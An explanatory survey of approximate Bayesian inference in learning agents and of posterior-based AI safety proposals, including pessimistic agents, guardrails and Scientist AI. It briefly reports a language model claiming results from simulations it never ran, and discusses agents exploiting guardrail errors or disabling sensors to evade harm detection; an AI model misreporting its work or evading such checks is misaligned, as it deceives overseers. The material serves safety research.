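An agent in a world with few states can compute its posterior exactly by counting transitions. Counting doesn't work for a robot that sees through a camera, because it may never see the same image twice. The robot can instead learn a neural world model, a network that takes the current state and an action and outputs a distribution over next states. Bayes' rule still defines a posterior over the network's weights, but with millions of weights nobody can compute the integral that normalizes it. The robot has to approximate the posterior, and theorems about exact posteriors don't automatically apply to the approximation.

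### What agents compute instead

The simplest approximation is an ensemble, in which the designer trains, say, ten networks from different random starting weights and treats each as a plausible model. This training does not ensure that the networks are a sample from the posterior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe particle methods that approximate the posterior more closely. These methods train the networks together and add a term that pushes them apart, so that they spread over the posterior.

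Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The usual family, called mean-field, gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others.

Ordinary training repeatedly moves a network's weights towards higher posterior probability. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sample from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step. The weights keep moving and, in the long run, spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. These proportions are exact only in the limit of tiny steps, and the method takes many steps.

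A small example shows how a mean-field approximation can mislead an agent. Suppose a robot's average slip is a + b on carpet and a − b on tile. The priors for a and b are independent standard normals, and each reading has noise with standard deviation 1. The robot takes 100 readings, all on carpet. The standard deviation of its belief about the average slip is as follows.

| | Carpet | Tile |
|---|---|---|
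| Prior | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The readings determine a + b, so under the exact posterior a large a goes with a small b. Independent distributions can't express this link, and the best mean-field fit gives both weights narrow distributions. With more carpet readings, the approximation concentrates on an average tile slip of 0, the prior mean, though the robot has never touched tile. The exact posterior would stay wide for tile, so the agent could tell that its learning was incomplete.

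*AIM* (2026) studies a method that trains a network to output approximate posteriors. It proves that an approximation is consistent if the exact posterior is consistent and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation tends to zero. In the carpet example, that divergence is about 48 nats after 100 readings and keeps growing, so the theorem doesn't apply. The approximation still converges to the true slip on carpet, so its on-path predictions can be good.

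### Weights and functions

Even an exact posterior over weights need not concentrate on one point. Zhang, Sun and Liang (2023) point out in *Sparse Deep Learning for Time Series Data* that one can reorder a network's hidden units, or rescale certain weights, without changing its output. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. Most priors treat the units alike, so the orderings have the same posterior probability however much data the agent collects. The hidden Markov model has a similar symmetry, since swapping the names of its states does not change the distribution of the observations.

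The posterior can converge on the function the network computes, which for a world model is the predicted distribution of next states. Contraction theorems for neural networks therefore usually measure distances between predictions. These distances average over the inputs in the data, so a world model can converge in this sense and still make wrong predictions for inputs that are rare in the data, such as tile.

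The distinction also matters for ensembles. Ten networks with very different weights may make nearly identical predictions, and then their agreement is weak evidence of how much the agent knows. For this reason, some particle methods push apart the networks' predictions instead of their weights.

### Contraction theorems for neural networks

Most of these theorems concern regression, in which the learner estimates an unknown function from noisy values at randomly drawn inputs. In 2018 Polson and Ročková proved that the posterior of a Bayesian neural network can contract at nearly the best possible rate. Their prior sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sampling from the posterior very slow. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved a similar result for dense networks with normal priors, which practitioners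 use most. This had not been proved earlier because nobody had shown that dense networks with bounded weights could approximate functions well enough.

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, use priors that allow occasional very large weights. Their posterior adapts to the smoothness of the function and to hidden simplicity in its structure. For the robot whose average next state depends on six variables with smoothness 2, a tenfold smaller error takes 100,000 times as much data, but only 1,000 times as much if the function is a chain of steps that each combine at most two variables. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) proves near-optimal rates for sparse networks over other classes of functions, also without knowing the smoothness in advance.

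In many of these theorems the prior changes with the number of observations, so an agent that updates one posterior as data arrive would have to start again each time. In October 2026, Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel removed this dependence for networks with one hidden layer in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*. Their prior first draws the number of hidden units, k, and then the weights. The main requirement is that the prior put enough mass near good approximations. A network with k units can approximate a function of d variables and smoothness β to within about k^(−β/d), so the prior must not make large k too improbable. Halving the probability with each extra unit is acceptable, but probabilities proportional to exp(−k²) are too small.

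The result covers smoothness up to 1. With six inputs and smoothness 1, a tenfold smaller error takes about 100 million times as much data, and no method can do much better for functions of that smoothness. The result is for a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1. It also requires clipping the sampled functions at a bound computed from the data, because a rare huge value could otherwise dominate the squared error.

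All these regression results assume independent inputs and normal noise. The closest result for learned dynamics is by Zhang, Sun and Liang, who prove posterior consistency for recurrent networks trained on a single time series. The series must be stationary, its dependence on the past must decay exponentially, and a sparse network must be able to approximate the true dynamics. The theorem doesn't include actions, so it doesn't cover an agent whose policy changes as it learns.

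Castillo and Egels also prove near-optimal rates for mean-field approximations. Of these theorems, this one is closest to what an agent computes, but it concerns the best member of the mean-field family, which training may not find. It bounds the average error over the input distribution, so the false certainty about tile can occur even when the theorem holds.

### Small errors can cause linear regret

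Posterior sampling has sublinear regret if the draws are exact. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that, in the multi-armed bandit, a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly. This can happen in two ways, and the machine illustrates both.

*The approximation can make the agent explore too much.* Suppose running fast is best, and the agent's exact posterior puts almost all its probability on models in which this is true. The approximation moves 1% of the probability to models in which running slow is best. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is only 0.01 nats, but the agent runs slow in 1% of episodes forever. It loses about 4,200 units of reward per million steps, while the regret of exact sampling grows only logarithmically.

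*The approximation can explore too little.* Suppose instead that the agent is wrongly 99% sure that slow is best, and the approximation drops the remaining 1%. The divergence, now measured from the approximation to the exact posterior, is again 0.01 nats. An agent that sampled from the exact posterior would run fast in one episode in a hundred and eventually discover its mistake. The agent using the approximation never runs fast, so its posterior never changes and the error stays at 0.01 nats.

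Only the second failure has a simple remedy. If the agent also picks actions at random, with probabilities that shrink to zero but sum to infinity over time, the exact posterior concentrates on the best action. An approximation within a fixed divergence of it must then concentrate too, because putting much probability where the exact posterior has almost none would make the divergence large. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear even if the allowed divergence is large. Variational inference minimises the same divergence, but the minimum isn't guaranteed to stay bounded. In the carpet example, the minimum is about 2 nats after 100 readings and still growing.

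Ensembles can also fail in the second way. If the posterior gives a 10% chance that running fast is best, then 35% of the time it is not best under any of ten independently drawn models. In that case, an agent that keeps those ten models and acts only on them will never run fast.

*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) shows that bounding the divergence in both directions is enough for sublinear regret with a method that acts on optimistic estimates instead of random draws. These theorems concern the worst approximation with a given error, so an agent may do much better in practice. But a bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state, so the failures also apply to agents with world models.

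### The cold posterior effect

If the model is right and the computation exact, Bayes' rule should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1/10 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and raising the prior density to the tenth power. For a network that classifies small photographs, predictions improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10 and were still better at 1/10,000 than at 1. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The Bayesian predictions at temperature 1 were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. The effect disappeared on artificial data drawn from the prior, which suggests that something in the model, and not just the sampler, was wrong for the real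 data.

Later papers differ on what causes the cold posterior effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used more accurate sampling and found that cold posteriors weren't needed for near-optimal performance. It attributed the effect largely to data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images). But Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the effect persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that, with moderately large samples, all temperatures in a fixed range give virtually the same predictions, though temperature can matter in small samples.

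Cheng and colleagues' experiments, published in November 2026, compare seven approximation methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference. Cooling had a strong effect for mean-field methods and a weaker one for particle methods, which also predicted best overall. Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation from *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), which shows that cooling can offset the excess width of mean-field predictions. In the carpet example, a temperature of 1/2 likewise reduces the mean-field uncertainty about carpet from 0.14 to the correct 0.10, but it makes the same reduction for tile, where the correct value is 1.41.

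Cooling carries an extra risk for an agent that explores by sampling, because a posterior at temperature 1/100 is typically about ten times too narrow. Cooling also doesn't match the theory, because the fractional posteriors in the contraction theorems give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, while a cold posterior gives them more.

### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

Cooling can help even an agent that must explore. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found this in deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the long-run value of each action without a model of the transitions. Their agent keeps ten networks, updates them by noisy gradient steps and explores by acting on one sampled network at a time. They tuned its settings for temperature 1 on one small video game. Over 50 runs per setting, lower temperatures still gave higher scores,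 even on that game. On Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, ten networks at temperature 0, which are simply ten best fits, also did better than the posterior.

Two of the model's assumptions proved wrong. One was the normal prior, which gives too little probability to large weights because the weights of trained agents had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Replacing it with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, improved scores with no further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks improved scores further and nearly closed the gap between temperatures 0 and 1 in three games.

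The other assumption concerned the likelihood. The agent learns from the difference between its value estimate for one step and the reward plus its estimate for the next, and its likelihood treats these differences as normally distributed. In all 19 environments, statistical tests rejected both the normal distribution and the logistic distribution that others have proposed. With a likelihood fitted to the true differences, temperature 1 beat temperature 0 in every game except one, where the agent learned nothing. Scores were still much lower than with the improved prior alone. The fitted likelihood may be hard to optimise because of its sharp peak.

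No contraction theorem covers this agent, because its data depend on its own estimates and its likelihood is wrong. The misspecification results suggest that a wrong likelihood can make the posterior concentrate in the wrong place with the wrong width.

### Language models that update beliefs

An agent's beliefs can be stored as text and updated by a language model. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a posterior sampling agent from three language models. The first reads a text description of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty and writes out one plausible version of the world. The second chooses actions that would be best in that world. The third revises the description after each episode. When the starting description mentions a Dirichlet prior, the third model tends to keep counts of transitions, as exact Bayesian updating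 does.

They tested it on a three-state version of RiverSwim, a chain where the large reward lies upstream. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, regret grew linearly. With o1-mini, which reasons before answering, regret was on par with that of exact posterior sampling over 40 runs, but planning errors returned when the river was longer. In a customer service task, the agent sometimes failed because GPT-4o's prior, a list of possible problems, omitted the real one. Adding the real problem to the list, with a probability chosen by GPT-4o, made the agent much better than the alternatives, as the grain of truth condition would suggest.

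The regret bounds for posterior sampling assume draws from the exact posterior, so they don't apply to this agent. A written description isn't a probability distribution, so one can't measure its error in nats either.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measured such errors by asking language models for explicit probabilities. In its ProteinWorld task, a model must identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to, using up to six experiments of its choice. The prompt gives the prior and the exact probability rules, so the model needs only to calculate. Each model played 40 games. Without reasoning, the models' answers were far from the exact posterior, and they ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the KL divergence from the exact posterior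 was close to zero, and the best model matched the exact Bayesian agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

In a harder version, the posterior has no formula. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the necessary method, but without tools it reported results from simulations it had never run. With code execution, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the exact Bayesian.

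The theorems for finite lists apply to the exact posterior in ProteinWorld because the prior gives the true class positive probability. The same guarantees hold for a language model that reproduces that posterior, as far as the chosen experiments distinguish the classes. The task supplies the candidates and their probabilities, which an agent learning an unknown world would have to write down itself.

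Language models can also give inconsistent probabilities in different conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three of them for the probabilities of related events in 30 scenarios. For almost every combination of model and basic probability rule, answers from separate conversations broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate was 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for another model. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs.

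Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *Position* that language models need not be Bayesian and that a separate controller should hold a posterior over a few quantities that matter for the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. With so few unknowns, the controller can compute its posterior exactly, and the classical theorems apply provided its likelihoods are right. Suppose a code checker is right 80% of the time and approves the same code three times. A controller that treats the approvals as independent multiplies the odds that the code works by 64, but if the checker only repeats its first answer, the correct factor is 4.

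## 2020 to 2026: posterior guarantees used for safety

Exploration is a poor way to learn about an action that might cause serious harm. Several researchers have used the posterior to decide which actions an agent should avoid. Their guarantees require the true theory of the world to keep some posterior weight, but don't require the posterior to concentrate on it. If an agent avoids whatever is dangerous under any theory with at least that much weight, it also avoids what is dangerous in reality.

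The agent that always runs the machine slowly never learns whether the breakage risks at slow and fast speed are (0.10, 0.30) or (0.10, 0.90). But if a risk above 0.5 is unacceptable, it only needs to know that 0.90 is still possible to rule out running the machine fast.

### The posterior floor

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a lower bound on the true theory's posterior probability. If the candidate theories are finite or countable in number and the prior gives the true theory a positive probability, then for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This holds however the data depend on the agent's actions.

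The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by

(the agent's averaged probability for the observation) / (the true probability of the observation).

The expected factor by which an observation multiplies W is the sum, over all possible observations, of the factor times the observation's true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the agent's own probabilities for those observations, which is at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale. For example, if the true slow-running risk is 0.10 and the agent considers 0.10 and 0.20 equally likely, W is 2. A breakage raises W to 3 and a safe step lowers it to 17/9, so its expected value after one step is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 17/9 = 2.

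By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. Bengio and his co-authors explain this with a share price. If the probability were higher, you could buy the share, sell it when it reached c times its starting price, and profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. Setting c = 1/δ gives the floor.

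With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the true theory has a prior probability of about 0.001, and with 95% probability its posterior probability never drops below about 0.00005.

No higher floor holds in general. Suppose the prior gives the true theory 0.01 and a rival 0.99. The first observation is a 1 with probability 0.05 under the truth and with certainty under the rival, and afterwards both theories predict fair coin flips. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's weight drops to 0.000505, just above the floor of 0.0005, and stays there forever because the two theories make the same predictions about all later data.

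### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already used the lower bound on the true environment's posterior weight to design a cautious agent. At each step, the agent ranks its candidate environments by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments.

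An agent that plans for the worst case explores very little, so it can defer decisions to a mentor, a person or policy that the designers trust. It samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and defers if the mentor's expected reward in that environment exceeds the agent's worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case expected reward is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. They assume that the candidate models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

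Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E, such as a fire in the machine hall. The designers don't have to define E or recognise it when it happens, though a program must be able to check for it cheaply enough. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

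The proof uses a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The prior gives this copy c times the weight of the true environment. Until E happens, the two predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at c, and a lower bound on the true environment's posterior weight, multiplied by c, is a lower bound on the copy's. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is always among the environments the agent keeps, and causing E has zero value there. The "hell" environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works the same way, but it kept their agent from ever finding a better policy.

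The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, keeping the probability below 5% requires the agent to consider environments that hold 99.99995% of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If that raised the true environment's weight to 0.5, 99.975% would be enough.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious is just as unlikely to cause a welcome event for the first time. It can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and one action gives twice the reward of the other. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter call the agent an idealization because nobody can compute its posterior except for very simple sets of environments.

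### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, placed such methods in a larger programme. They argue that testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss a failure and the world changes after the tests. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
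- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), Dalrymple et al. rank world models from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1. Bayesian inference over theories is one of their routes to level 2 and possibly higher. They favour it because many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, whereas a posterior over theories can show that several are still possible.

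Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. First, a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least 0.90 over 100 steps, though this bound falls to about 0.37 over 1,000. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

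### Bounding harm with a cautious theory

Bengio and colleagues develop a verifier called a guardrail, a program separate from the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

When one of several theories is correct but it is not known which, the average of their risk estimates can be far too low if most of them underestimate the risk. The highest estimate is never too low, but it may come from a theory the data have all but ruled out. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which theories to consider.

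For independent data, the rule is to multiply each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and to use the theory with the largest product. Doob's theorem implies that the true theory eventually has the highest weight. From then on, a different theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the chosen theory never predicts less harm than the true theory.

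The theorem doesn't establish when that point arrives. Suppose the agent gives even odds to fast-running risks of 0.30 and 0.90. Multiplying each risk by its probability gives 0.15 and 0.45, so the guardrail uses 0.90. A single safe fast step is seven times as likely under the lower risk, so observing one changes the products to about 0.26 and 0.11, and the guardrail switches to 0.30. If the true risk is 0.90, the guardrail makes this switch after the first fast step with probability 0.10.

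When the agent's choices influence the data, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory, so the guardrail relies on a lower bound on that theory's posterior weight. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Its bound on the probability of harm is the highest probability that any of the remaining theories predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and the bound is never below the true probability of harm.

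For example, suppose four theories have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, the set contains the first two. With α = 0.05, it also contains the third, and if harm is certain under that theory, the bound rises to 1. A smaller α makes the bound more reliable but more restrictive.

In the example with the two fast-running risks, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.025. After one safe fast step, the dangerous theory still has a weight of 0.125, so it stays in the set. A second safe fast step in a row reduces its weight to 0.02 and removes it, but if the true risk is 0.90, the first two fast steps are both safe only 1% of the time.

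Bengio and his co-authors also give a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. It is often useless. For example, with 1,024 theories, the bound is about 10 if one theory has a weight of 0.001 and predicts harm with probability 0.5.

### The exploding bandit

The guardrails were tested on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories. Every reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the agent tends to choose arms that look good under its posterior.

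If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling the best arm causes an explosion about half the time. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm. Bengio and his co-authors ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several thresholds.

| Probability of harm the guardrail uses | Result |
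|---|---|
| The true one, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| The posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The theory with the largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
| The worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocks almost every arm |
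| The worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely blocks an arm |

Even a guardrail that uses the true model allows many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of setting off an explosion.

For intermediate α, the plausible-theory guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem guarantees little at these settings, because it only ensures that the bound is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less once α reaches about 0.001. In a separate run without blocking or explosions, the bound was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees.

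That overall success rate is misleading at large α. For arms whose true probability of exploding was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm. Its overestimates were mostly for less dangerous arms, where they matter less.

### Objections and replies

All these bounds assume that the prior gives the true model positive probability. In an appendix, Bengio et al. show what can happen when it doesn't, using a fair coin and a prior split equally between two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is p and that it is 1 − p. As in Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the posterior keeps shifting between the two and never converges. If heads means harm and p is 0.8, both guardrails will at times use 0.2 as the probability of harm when the true probability is 0.5.

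Cohen and Hutter answer this objection by enlarging the set of candidates. They regard the assumption that the set contains the true environment as innocuous if it includes every environment a program can simulate, but the posterior is then impossible to compute. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine how a risky decision could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Their paper does not derive such a bound and lists it as an open problem.

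Even when the true theory is among the candidates, the posterior is hard to compute, and finding all the plausible theories is much harder. The paper suggests training neural networks to sample from the posterior and to search for cautious theories, with Monte Carlo methods to improve the samples. But an approximation can understate the uncertainty that the guardrail depends on. For example, a guardrail that relied on the robot's mean-field approximation would have been falsely certain about tile. The agent that proposes actions might also learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates, and the paper offers no solution to that.

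The agent also can't distinguish between theories that differ only where it has no data. A guardrail makes this worse by blocking the actions that would distinguish them. With a threshold of 0.5 and even odds on the two pairs of risks, it blocks every fast run. If the true risk is 0.30, the agent keeps losing reward, like the earlier agents that got stuck running slow. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using Cohen and Hutter's mentor to show which actions are harmless. In this example, with α just below 0.025, about four fast runs by an engineer would typically remove the dangerous theory from the set.

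Theories that fit the data equally well can also differ about what harm is. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors record it. Their predictions are identical while the sensors work, so the data can't distinguish them until the agent disables a sensor, and then the data favour the second. The proposed solution is a very small α, which with high probability keeps both theories in the set until the sensors first fail. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

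### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It could help researchers and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI.

The 2024 bounds assume an exact posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely training is to produce a network that departs from the posterior in a dangerous way. The network, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that one statement is true given another. It is trained to match the posterior given a fixed dataset.

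The dataset separates observations from claims. For example, it records as a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website said the Earth accelerates upwards, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to repeat what people say.

A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. The estimate approximates a posterior average, not the prediction of the worst plausible theory.

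The main theorem groups all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, at any level of loss, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

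The theorem is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small. R should be small for harms that require many coordinated errors. If a plan succeeds only when the guardrail wrongly approves 30 separate answers, and a random Predictor makes each error independently with probability 1/10, the share of dangerous Predictors is 10⁻³⁰. For a harm that takes a single error, the share is 1/10, so the argument doesn't cover it.

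C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Researchers who later observe those effects can add them only to the dataset for a new training run. Within one run, the Predictor's outputs can't influence its training data, as in the classical theorems of Doob and Schwartz.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a network that developed goals nobody rewarded would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that networks that do so are rare at every level of loss. C would be large if training favoured these networks for some other reason, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

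The paper also assumes that the candidate models include a correct one, on the grounds that models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length can express every known scientific model. It assumes, without proof, that the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues. For some parts of the system, including the program that would sort raw text into observations and claims, the paper gives only requirements.

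The theorem measures danger by the risk under the posterior, which can differ from the true risk. If the data gave 99% weight to a risk of 0.30 from running fast when the true risk was 0.90, a Predictor that reproduced this posterior would count as safe. The paper treats whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question. It also excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

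Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that newer research extends the design to a capable agent. Bengio believes the agent can keep the Predictor's safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may come too late, because the leading companies' models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.
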